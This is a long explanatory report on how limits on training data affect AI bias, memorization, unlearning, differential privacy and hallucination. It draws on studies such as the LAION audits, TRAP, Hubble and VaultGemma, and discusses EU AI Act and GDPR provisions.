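This analysis does not account for mistakes in the records. If doctors often failed to diagnose sepsis in one group, a model trained on more of those records would repeat the failure more precisely. The analysis also assumes that new records resemble the old ones, but a hospital that has used all its own records must get more from elsewhere. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found that adding data from dissimilar sources can make a model less accurate both overall and for its worst-off group.

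In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used data from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured how accuracy changed for each ethnic group. For one hospital, adding records from any of the others made the model more accurate for Black and White patients but almost always less accurate for patients in the category "other". Raising a group's share of the data did not reliably help that group, and neither did choosing hospitals whose patients resembled the target hospital's. Combining extra data with a correction to the trained model's predicted probabilities worked best.

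These results count against the idea that more data is a general cure for bias, but they are noisy. Each test used 400 patients. A group that makes up 5% of them has 20 patients, so one extra mistake lowers its accuracy by five percentage points. Tan and colleagues repeated each test on five splits of the data, which reduces the noise, but they could still have missed a modest benefit from better representation.

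### What happened as image datasets grew

The best-known evidence that larger datasets can increase bias comes from audits of LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web images. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared a version with 400 million images to one with 2 billion. They ran samples of the captions through a hate speech classifier, which flagged 0.298% of them in the smaller version and 0.344% in the larger. That is a rise of about 15%. (Their headline figure of 12% is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of one margin of error with the bottom of the other.)

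LAION's makers also loosened the filter that checks whether a caption matches its image for the larger version, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the rise. The audit therefore shows that this larger dataset was worse, but does not establish whether larger datasets are necessarily worse.

A second audit looked at the models. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, took standardized portraits of 597 people, all in the same gray T-shirt, and had image models trained on each version choose among eight labels, including "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The results depended on the size of the model:

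| Share labeled "criminal" | 400 million images | 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| Black men, largest model | 12% | 77% |
| Latino men, largest model | 2% | 71% |
| White men, largest model | 8% | 61% |
| Black men, smaller model | 89% | 49% |
| Latino men, smaller model | 84% | 38% |

More data made the largest model much more likely to label people criminals and made the smaller one less likely to. The result for the largest model is less clear than it looks because, for Black and Latino men, use of "criminal" rose about as much as use of "suspicious person" fell, so the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. Use of "human being" fell most for White women. The 2024 audit warns that these models are brittle and that a different choice of labels could reverse the findings. Although the audit is only weak evidence that adding data causes racial bias, it is good evidence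 that adding data doesn't remove it.

Later work suggests that bias depends more on the content of the data than on the amount. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in the smaller version of the dataset. People who looked Middle Eastern appeared alongside crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the images would predict, and people who looked Black about one and a half times as often. The researchers also counted how often each of several thousand words, such as "sailor", appeared with images of men or of women. These counts alone predicted 60–70% of the variation in the models' gender bias from word to word. For ethnicity, this analysis was inconclusive because too few images of people who weren't White appeared with each word.

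If the gender association a model learns for a word depends largely on the ratio of men to women in the images paired with it, deleting a random fifth of the images should change little, because the ratio stays about the same. Doubling the dataset with similar images should have little effect for the same reason. A developer who wants less bias has to choose which images to add or remove, and minimization rules help only if they lead developers to make that choice.

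### When some groups opt out more than others

People don't opt out with a dataset's balance in mind, so opt-outs can change its makeup by accident. Suppose a hospital has 9,000 records from one group and 1,000 from another, and that the error for each group is 0.10 + 3/√n, where n is the number of records from that group. With unlimited data, both groups would have an error of 10%, so the entire gap between their error rates is due to variance.

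| | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 13.2% | 19.5% | 6.3 points |
| 20% of the larger and 50% of the smaller group opt out | 13.5% | 23.4% | 9.9 points |
| The same total, removed evenly | 13.6% | 20.8% | 7.2 points |

The hospital loses 2,300 records, or 23%, in both of the last two rows. Removing them evenly widens the gap by 0.9 points, while the uneven opt-outs widen it by 3.6 points. The average error over all patients is nearly the same in the two cases, at 14.3% and 14.5%, so a stopping rule based on the average would not detect the difference in the gap.

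A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. The hospital could close this gap by deleting 8,000 records from the larger group, but both groups would then have an error of 19.5% and nobody would be better off.

There is little evidence on whether minorities object to AI training more often than other people. The closest comparison is medical research. *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records* (Kho et al., 2009) reviewed 17 studies in which researchers asked patients for permission to use their records. The patients who agreed differed from those who didn't, but the differences had no consistent direction or size, so one hospital might lose mostly older patients and another mostly younger ones. Refusal rates in medicine are also a poor guide to how many people will opt out of AI training, because patients who ignore a consent request count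 as refusing, while people who ignore Meta's objection form count as agreeing.

Website opt-outs seem to have had the opposite effect from the one Google fears, at least across languages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the Swiss model Apertus lost about twice as large a share of its English text as of its text in other languages, and English could best withstand the loss. But the figure for other languages is an average over many, and some small ones may have lost much more.

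Uneven opt-outs would also do less harm if a model could learn about one group from another's data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested this by fine-tuning models on datasets of constant size while raising one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data included none of them as when it included only them. But a model that detects skin lesions did almost 10% worse on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

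Contrary to the usual explanations, a group's sensitivity didn't depend consistently on how rare it was in the earlier training data or how badly the model had performed on it before. Alloula and colleagues propose that it depends on how differently the model represents the groups internally before fine-tuning. If the model already represents X-rays of old and young patients in nearly the same way, it learns about both groups from either group's images. They proved a limited version of this, for when a developer retrains only a model's last layer, and found supporting correlations in four datasets.

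If they are right, a developer could estimate in advance which groups' opt-outs would hurt. However, the experiments replaced one group's data with another's, so they didn't test what happens when a dataset shrinks. They also concern fine-tuning, where a model can still use what it learned earlier. When people opt out of pretraining, there may be nothing to make up for the missing data.

### Filters that remove minority speech

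Filters remove text even when no one has objected, and they too can affect some groups more than others. Birhane and colleagues' 2023 audit cites research in which hate speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive far more often than other tweets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) measured the effect of a cruder filter on C4, a large collection of web text. The filter dropped every page containing a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. It removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but about 6% of those in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially likely to be removed.

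That filter looked for obscenity, not personal data, and Dodge and colleagues used software to guess each document's dialect. But a filter for special category data could easily have a similar effect, because it would search for words people use to discuss their ethnicity, religion or sexuality. If a developer used a simple word list for the filtering suggested in the Council's June draft, it might protect minorities' privacy but also delete most of what they write about their own lives.

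Tools that mask names can work better for some groups than for others. In *In the Name of Fairness*, Xiao and colleagues (2023) inserted names typical of different groups into 100 clinical notes and ran nine de-identification tools on them. Most of the tools missed some groups' names significantly more often than others'. The missed names stay in the training data, so those patients get less privacy than everyone else.

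### Measuring bias without sensitive data

A hospital can't find out whether an alarm misses more cases in one ethnic group unless it knows which patients belong to that group. The US government has had this problem for decades. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies share personal records, and the Paperwork Reduction Act makes collecting new data slow. In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to assess whether their programs served racial groups equally. The Stanford study *The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (King et al., 2023) examined how the agencies responded.

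Hardly anyone objected in principle to the assessments on privacy grounds, but major agencies didn't collect data on race, and the Privacy Act could prevent them from linking their records to those of an agency that did. Until 2022, the Department of Agriculture filled in missing entries for race by "visual observation", meaning staff guessed from people's appearance. These problems are direct evidence that limits on personal data can make bias harder to find, although bureaucracy and poor data systems were also to blame, and the study concerned government programs more than AI models. The agencies also lost their mandate when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

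When a disparity is large, estimates of an unrecorded trait can be accurate enough to reveal it. The US tax authority doesn't record race, but in 2023 researchers from Stanford, the Treasury and other institutions estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighborhoods. They found that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

Smaller disparities are easier to miss because wrong guesses mix the groups together. The alarm that missed 72 of 900 cases in one group and 28 of 100 in another had a gap of 20 percentage points between its miss rates. If the hospital guesses each patient's group and is right 90% of the time, it will put 180 patients in the smaller group, half of whom don't belong there. It will then calculate a miss rate of 18% for that group and about 8% for the other, so the measured gap will be about 10 points, half the real one.

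Guesses about ethnicity are often worse than that. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the ethnicity of people in 648 images. The labelers' agreement scored 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The classifier agreed with the labelers about as well as they agreed with each other. A company that guesses ethnicity is also still subject to privacy law, since an inferred ethnicity can itself be special category data. The EU's AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort individuals by race, though it exempts the labeling of lawfully acquired datasets.

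Even with correct labels, measuring bias requires a reasonable number of people in each group. If the smaller group has 28 misses in 100 cases, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 37%. With 7 misses in 25 cases, the range would be about 14% to 48%. Data limits can therefore hide bias in small groups, where they are also most likely to cause it.

### The AI Act's rules on representative and sensitive data

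The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, can give developers reasons to collect more data than minimization rules favor. Article 10 requires the data behind high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The data must also suit the groups of people on whom customers will use the system. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must look for and take steps against biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination.

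These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and essential services, as well as some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a recent amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, which would probably include the sepsis alarm. Once the duties apply, a hospital's supplier will have a good reason to give a privacy regulator for needing so many records from a small group, because the law will require its data to represent that group.

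The amendment also added Article 4a, in force since July 2026, which allows companies to use special category data to detect and correct bias. (Sex and age aren't special categories, so a company can compare error rates for men and women without it.) The original Act had a similar exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems. As the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the new article extends it to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organizations that use them. These newcomers can rely on it only for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case the use of sensitive data must be "strictly necessary", and the company has to meet six conditions:

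- It can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data.
- It limits reuse of the sensitive data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people with a duty of confidentiality see the data.
- It doesn't transfer the data to other parties or let them have access.
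- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The duty to try other data first is reasonable, but the alternatives have limits. An anonymous table of missed cases by ethnic group would give the hospital all the information it needs, but somebody has to compile it from records that contain ethnicity. Synthetic patient records can reproduce only the patterns in the data used to generate them, so they are unlikely to expose a disparity that nobody has recorded.

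The ban on sharing could cause more trouble. A hospital with 25 sepsis cases in a small group can't measure the group's miss rate precisely unless it pools its records with those of other hospitals. The ban seems to rule out pooling for data used under Article 4a, and it may also prevent independent auditors from seeing the data. Each hospital could instead share only its totals, if they are anonymous. Deletion raises a similar difficulty, because a bias can return when a hospital's monitors or mix of patients change, and the hospital would have to collect the sensitive data again to detect it.

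The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, reviewed the Commission's draft in January 2026 and accepted the basic idea of using sensitive data to look for bias. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they acknowledged that this creates risks for the people in the data, but pointed out that undetected bias may put many more people at risk once a system is on the market.

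The EDPB and EDPS had reservations about the scope of the exception. The Commission had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk systems and to "necessary and proportionate" for other systems. The EDPB and EDPS asked for "strictly necessary" throughout, and the final law uses it. For systems that are not high-risk, they also wanted to limit the exception to cases where the bias could do serious enough harm to justify using such data, and they asked for examples of systems that would qualify. The final text names the kinds of harm that count but doesn't set a threshold for how serious they must be.

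They also objected that the draft said companies "may" use sensitive data this way, which left it unclear whether companies outside the high-risk rules had a duty to look for bias. The lawmakers kept "may" and stated that these companies have no such duty. A company whose chatbot serves some ethnic groups badly can therefore lawfully decide not to check for bias. It also has a reason not to check, because it has to meet the six conditions only if it does.

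## Memorization, deletion and training with formal privacy guarantees

A model can't leak a phone number that wasn't in its training data, but this protects only the people whose data the developer leaves out. For the people who remain, a smaller dataset can make leaks more likely, because the model has fewer examples to learn from and fits each one more closely.

### How models memorize

A model that trains on thousands of job applications first learns what they have in common, such as the usual format of an address. If training continues, it can improve its predictions further only by memorizing details that the applications don't share, such as one applicant's address. Someone who prompts the model in the right way may then be able to extract that address.

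Researchers test for memorization in two main ways. In an extraction test, they prompt the model and check whether its output contains training text. In a membership inference test, they check whether the model is more confident about a record than about a similar record from outside its training data. They often express the result as the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random outside record, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A model can reveal that a patient was in its training data without reproducing her record, and if everyone in the dataset has cancer, that reveals her diagnosis.

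Repetition in the training data greatly increases memorization. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted templated biographies and other texts into a web dataset up to 256 times each, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the larger model, trained on 500 billion tokens, a simple membership test scored 0.54 on biographies that appeared once, 0.90 on those that appeared 16 times and 1.0 on those that appeared 64 times. Removing duplicates is therefore a form of minimization that protects people while taking little information away from the model.

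The amount of other text in the training data also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized the same inserted texts more strongly on nearly every test when the dataset had 100 billion tokens instead of 500 billion. They recommend diluting sensitive data with more text. This counts against crude minimization, because cutting harmless text leaves the remaining personal data more concentrated. But an 8% cut in harmless text, the size that Fan and colleagues measured for website opt-outs, would raise the concentration by only about 9%, far less than the fivefold difference between the two datasets.

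### Small datasets and rare records

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, and they often contain a company's most sensitive records. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, a study from September 2026, examined what makes models memorize such records. They split each dataset at random into two halves, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities that the two models gave to a sensitive detail:

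advantage = average over the detail's tokens of [log p(model that saw the record) − log p(model that did not)]

When two models are each trained on a different half of the data, comparing the probabilities they assign cancels out anything both models learned. If one model gives an applicant's phone number a probability of 1 in 100 and the other gives it 1 in a million, the first has probably memorized the number.

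The experiments used student essays with labeled personal details, published medical cases with invented patient numbers added, and invented job applications. Memorization rose on all three as the dataset shrank. In one series of tests, a model with 160 million parameters was trained on 20 applicants and gave their secret codes about 5,500 times the probability it gave the codes of applicants outside its training data. The ratio was 2.7 when the training data covered 2,198 applicants.

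Those models were trained past the point where a developer would normally stop, which is when performance on held-out data is best. Stopping there reduced the average ratio in that series from about 112 to 2.6, but models trained on smaller datasets still leaked more.

A company that cuts its fine-tuning data from 2,000 customers to 200 therefore exposes fewer people but puts each of them at greater risk. Suppose each customer's risk of a leak was 1% before the cut, so the company could expect 20 leaks. If the risk rises to 5%, it can expect 10 leaks. If it rises to 20%, it can expect 40, twice as many as before the cut. The experiments don't show which is more likely for a real company, but they show that the number of records is a poor measure of privacy.

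Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested what happens to rare records. Of their 2,000 training examples, 20 asked for an applicant's favorite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application, so the model could only memorize it. When trained on those 20 examples alone, the model reached its best held-out performance after one pass. When trained on all 2,000, it kept improving on the other 1,980 for about ten passes and saw the 20 numbers again on each pass. It memorized the numbers far more strongly as a result. In the smaller of two models, exact extraction succeeded seven times as often as after training on the 20 examples alone, and in the larger model it succeeded twice as often.

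An earlier example showed that a company that watches only average error may stop collecting data too early for a small group. Here, watching only average error makes the company train for too long. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied enormously between repeated runs. A similar test with medical cases as the rare records found a strong effect in a small model but none in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the common examples within one or two passes through the training data.

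Data from real patients provide better evidence that rare records are more exposed. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) trained 200 models on random halves of each of seven medical datasets, including X-rays, heart recordings and emergency department records. They could then compare models trained on each patient's data with models trained without it. Membership inference did little better than guessing when averaged over all records, but it was almost always right for a few patients.

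Those patients came disproportionately from small groups. In the emergency department data, Black patients appeared among the most exposed 1% of records 31% more often than in the whole dataset, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often. In a set of mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% as in the whole set, although the models were predicting breast density and were not given the tumor findings. Knolle and colleagues found a weak to moderate correlation between group size and risk, so size explains only part of this pattern.

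The medical study fits Ganesh and colleagues' warning about the exposure of minorities, although it didn't test minimization. It is also relevant to the EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous, because a developer could report a low average risk even if an attacker can identify a handful of patients nearly every time.

### How one person's data affect another's

When people opt in or out of training, their choices affect what a model reveals about others as well as about themselves. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on this text, gave it 25,000 short prompts from random web pages, and counted the addresses in its answers.

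In the first experiment, only the number of addresses in the training data changed. A model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and a model trained on all of them revealed 283. Adding addresses also exposed more of those already in the data. The model trained on all the addresses revealed up to about 7.5 times as many of the first 10% as a model trained on only that 10%.

This result may not conflict with the finding that larger datasets leak less, because the experiments changed different things. Wei and colleagues added text without any of the inserted biographies, whereas Borkar and colleagues added more addresses to the same text. The tests also differed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues asked about a known person's details, while random prompts reveal an address only if the model generates one. A model trained on many addresses probably generates them more often.

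An address can also become extractable long after a model was last trained on it. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which a model didn't reveal an address at first but did so after further training on other text. When they removed later text containing the names in those addresses and repeated that stage of training, the model revealed only 10 of the 177. So training on one person's address can make a model reveal the address of someone else with the same name. Wei and colleagues suggest putting sensitive data early in training, because the models in their tests later forgot it. That protection may fail if the later data contain similar names.

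Borkar and colleagues deleted every address the model had revealed and fine-tuned the original model again without them. The new model no longer revealed the deleted addresses, but it revealed others that had been safe before. The same prompts stopped revealing addresses only after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, more than retraining without deletion did. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to extraction in the first model.

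These results cover only email addresses and fine-tuning, so they may not hold for other personal details or for pretraining. Still, they suggest that masking a whole category, such as every email address, works better than removing people one at a time as they object. Masking the category leaves no other addresses for the model to reveal, and the model can still learn from the surrounding text.

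### Deleting data from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company can delete a person's row from a database, but a model has no such row. Training spreads the influence of every record over billions of parameters, which also hold what the model learned from other records. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that lawyers still debate whether and how Article 17 applies to models.

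The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete their records from the dataset and train a new model from scratch, so that the records can't influence it. This is very expensive for a large model, although a company can collect deletion requests and handle many in one retraining. It can also train separate parts of a system on separate portions of the data from the start, so that each request requires retraining only one part.

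Retraining guarantees less than people may expect. Bogen and colleagues stress that a retrained model can still produce information resembling what its developer removed, because it generalizes from other data. Retraining can also expose someone else's information, as the email experiment showed.

Approximate unlearning takes less computation than retraining. The developer changes the trained model's parameters, aiming for the model that retraining would have produced. One common method reverses training on the records to be forgotten, which makes the model less likely to produce that text, while a second term in the training objective is meant to preserve everything else. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that many techniques sold as unlearning don't aim to match a retrained model. These techniques train a model not to disclose information and are tested only on whether it does,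 so a company that uses them hasn't deleted the information's influence on the model.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested how long forgetting lasts. One method lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the texts it was supposed to forget from 78.9% to 66–71%, depending on the settings. It lowered accuracy on texts the model was supposed to keep by about as much, 7 to 13 percentage points. After one more training pass over the forgotten texts, accuracy on them returned to about 77%.

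Retraining a model on the forgotten texts is a demanding test of deletion, because anyone who can do it already has the texts. Training on unrelated text can also bring the knowledge back, though more slowly. This is more worrying, because developers routinely fine-tune models on new data and could undo a deletion by accident. When Xu and colleagues sent a long series of deletion requests, like those a real company would receive, some methods damaged the whole model, sometimes permanently.

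Wei and colleagues had a cleaner comparison, because they had also trained a model without the inserted texts. They tried to make the 8-billion-parameter model forget half of the texts it had been trained on 256 times and keep the other half. None of the three methods made it match the model trained without the texts without also damaging its memory of the similar texts it was meant to keep.

A deployed product may hold data outside the model if it keeps notes on its users, searches a company's files or passes information to other programs. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), concludes that tests of the model alone can't establish that a person's data are gone from such a product or will stay gone after updates. All this favors removing unnecessary records before training, because the developer then never has to work out how to delete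 them.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any one record can matter. Take a dataset D and a second dataset D′ that differs from it by one record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including a record can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from a tiny additional allowance called δ (delta). If there is a 1% chance of getting a model that reveals a patient's diagnosis without her record, the chance is at most about 7.4% with it. An attacker who thought it 50% likely that she was in the dataset could become at most about 88% sure after studying the model. These are worst-case limits, and the real effect of a record is usually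 much smaller.

Developers most often achieve this by changing the ordinary training procedure. At each step, they:

1. Draw a random batch of examples.
2. Calculate each example's gradient, g, which is the change to the model's parameters that would best fit that example.
3. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C, so that no example can push harder than the limit: g × min(1, C ÷ length of g).
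4. Add up the shortened gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and use the average to adjust the model.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total, and plan the training so that the total stays within the chosen ε and δ.

Without a limit on how much each record can change the model, a single odd record could have an effect too large for any reasonable amount of noise to hide. Choosing batches at random also helps, because an attacker can't know whether a record was used in a given step.

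### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a model with 1 billion parameters that Google pretrained entirely with this method. At its release, it was the largest open model trained privately from the start. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, that it had used for an earlier model, Gemma 2. Training took 100,000 steps, and the model saw each example about four times on average. Each step used a very large batch, about 518,000 examples, which reduces the effect of the noise.

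The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a δ of about one in nine billion, and it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, rather than whole documents or people. Google split long documents over several sequences and drew some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. Under the standard rule for combining guarantees, seven copies multiply ε by seven. At ε = 14, the text's presence could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 1.2 million (e^14), so the guarantee is almost meaningless for text repeated that often. Google drew documents from most sources fewer than three times each, but a person discussed on hundreds of web pages still gets little formal protection.

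The practical results were better than this worst case. Google took about a million samples of training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it continued with the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. Google detected no memorization, while every earlier and later Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. The test checks for long passages, so it could miss a single memorized phone number.

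The cost in performance was large, as these scores (in percent) show:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 must come from that model's newer design and training methods, so the gap in the table is larger than the loss caused by private training. The gap on trivia is still expected, because a fact that appears in only a few sequences can hardly influence a model whose training limits the influence of each sequence. The model may invent an answer instead.

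### Who pays for the protection

In 2019, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that differentially private training lowered accuracy most for small groups. One reason is that the added noise can drown out a small group's contribution. If the noise on a parameter is typically about 10 and each patient's gradient pushes that parameter by 0.1, a thousand patients who push the same way contribute 100, well above the noise. Twenty patients with a rare disease contribute only 2. Patients with rare diseases also tend to have longer gradients, because the model predicts them badly, so the limit on gradient length shortens theirs the most.

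Later work broadly supports this but suggests that it doesn't always hold. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that differential privacy reliably reduces membership inference but can severely reduce a model's usefulness for underrepresented groups. According to *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), earlier research shows that private training can either preserve or erode fairness. Privacy protection can also differ between groups. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) narrowed these differences, without making the models less useful, by adapting the gradient limit to each group during private training. A hospital that used this method for ethnic groups would presumably need special category data.

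Differential privacy may reduce accuracy most for small groups, which are often the most exposed without it. A hospital can lessen this problem by collecting more records from a small group, since forty patients contribute twice as much to training as twenty while the amount of noise stays the same.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy models must lose under differential privacy. Knolle and colleagues found that it reduced privacy risk for all patients, and they cite recent work in which medical models with strong guarantees lost very little accuracy. They also found that some patients who had contributed several records faced more risk than a strong guarantee for single records allowed, and therefore recommend guarantees that cover all of a patient's records together. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, however, found in fine-tuning tests that differential privacy reduced memorization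 to the level of an untrained model only when it also removed most of the gains from fine-tuning.

The TRAP study is named for its alternative, which penalizes the model whenever it gives a token more probability than a reference model trained on the other half of the data does. This removed most of the memorization with little loss of performance, even for the 20 favorite numbers. But the method has no mathematical guarantee, the study didn't test it against attackers who adapt to it, and the finished model learns directly from only half the data.

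### Whether differential privacy counts as minimization

Unlike data minimization, differential privacy limits what a model reveals rather than what data an organization uses. Google trained VaultGemma, its differentially private model, on the same data as Gemma 2, with the same filtering of some personal information, so differential privacy didn't reduce the amount of data used. The noise added during training also doesn't protect the stored training data from someone who breaks into the company's servers.

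Differential privacy can conflict with data minimization. The noise needed to hide one person stays the same as a dataset grows, so it affects results less in a large dataset than in a small one. A developer that adopts differential privacy therefore has a reason to collect more data.

With differential privacy, a model would turn out nearly the same without any one person's record, but that doesn't make the data as a whole unnecessary. A model can depend very little on each of 100,000 patients and still be useless without their data as a group.

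Under the GDPR, differential privacy can support a developer's claim that its model is anonymous and count in the developer's favor in the balancing test. It could also count as a less intrusive alternative under the necessity test, but only if it works "just as effectively". A model that answers fewer than a third as many trivia questions as a comparable model trained without it probably doesn't meet that standard. For a sepsis alarm, the loss in performance might be small enough for a regulator to insist on differential privacy, though the hospital would still have to justify including surnames in the training data.

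## Calibration and invented facts

A model trained on less data, or trained privately like VaultGemma, learns fewer facts. This does limited harm if the model answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, because a nurse who asks for a dose will then look it up. But the nurse may use a wrong dose if the model invents one. The harm therefore depends on whether the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy, or whether it fills the gaps with invented facts, which researchers call hallucinations.

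Language models often invent facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Facts that appear only once

A birthday is an arbitrary fact. It can't be worked out from a person's name, so a model can give it reliably only if the training data contained it. Sums are different because a model can learn to add. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that errors about arbitrary facts have a statistical cause that remains even if every training document is true.

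The argument starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear there only once, the sample has probably missed many others. The share of records whose fact appears nowhere else in the sample estimates the chance that the next record will concern a fact the sample lacks. Pretraining text keeps introducing new facts at about this rate, so a model that imitates the text well will also state new facts at about this rate. But the model has no way to distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and most possible statements are false. For example, 364 of a person's 365 possible birthdays are wrong. Nearly all the model's new claims will therefore be false.

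Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. W is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance and shrinks as the dataset grows. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces answers to which it assigns a probability above 1/W with how often those answers appear in real text. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate is at most about s, so the bound is nearly exact for large datasets.

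The formal definition in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, so a fact that appears twice counts twice in the denominator. This is easy to get wrong because the introduction's example, in which 20% of birthday facts appear once, sounds like a share of distinct facts.

The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that users ask about the same things as the training text, and that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the data are noisy or the questions unfamiliar. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because a name often hints at someone's nationality or age, so a model can guess some personal facts better than chance. A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), separates two conclusions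 that people tend to merge: that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate, and that it does so at about the rate of missing facts.

A model can avoid these errors if its δ is large. For example, a model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but its δ is large because it imitates its training text very badly. Calibration here means matching the training text, not matching stated confidence to accuracy, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure can be poorly calibrated in this sense even if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero because any mismatch leaves the model an easy way to predict better. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

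### Thinning a dataset

Suppose a dataset records the birthdays of 1,000 people, 300 of them once and 700 twice. That makes 1,700 records, of which 300, or 18%, are the only record of their fact. Now the developer drops each record with a probability of one half. On average this happens:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded twice | 700 | 175 |
| People recorded once | 300 | 500 |
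| People not recorded | 0 | 325 |
| Records | 1,700 | 850 |
| Share of records that are single | 18% | 59% |

The number of single records rises because half of the 700 pairs lose one record and keep the other. The share of single records, 59%, is a good estimate of what the model has missed. If users ask one question about the person in each of the 850 dropped records, 500 of the questions, also 59%, concern someone the thinned dataset no longer covers.

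With so few records, the formula guarantees nothing, because its chance term alone is greater than 1. With 10 million records in the same proportions and a perfectly calibrated model, the lowest possible error rate would be about 13% before thinning and 53% after.

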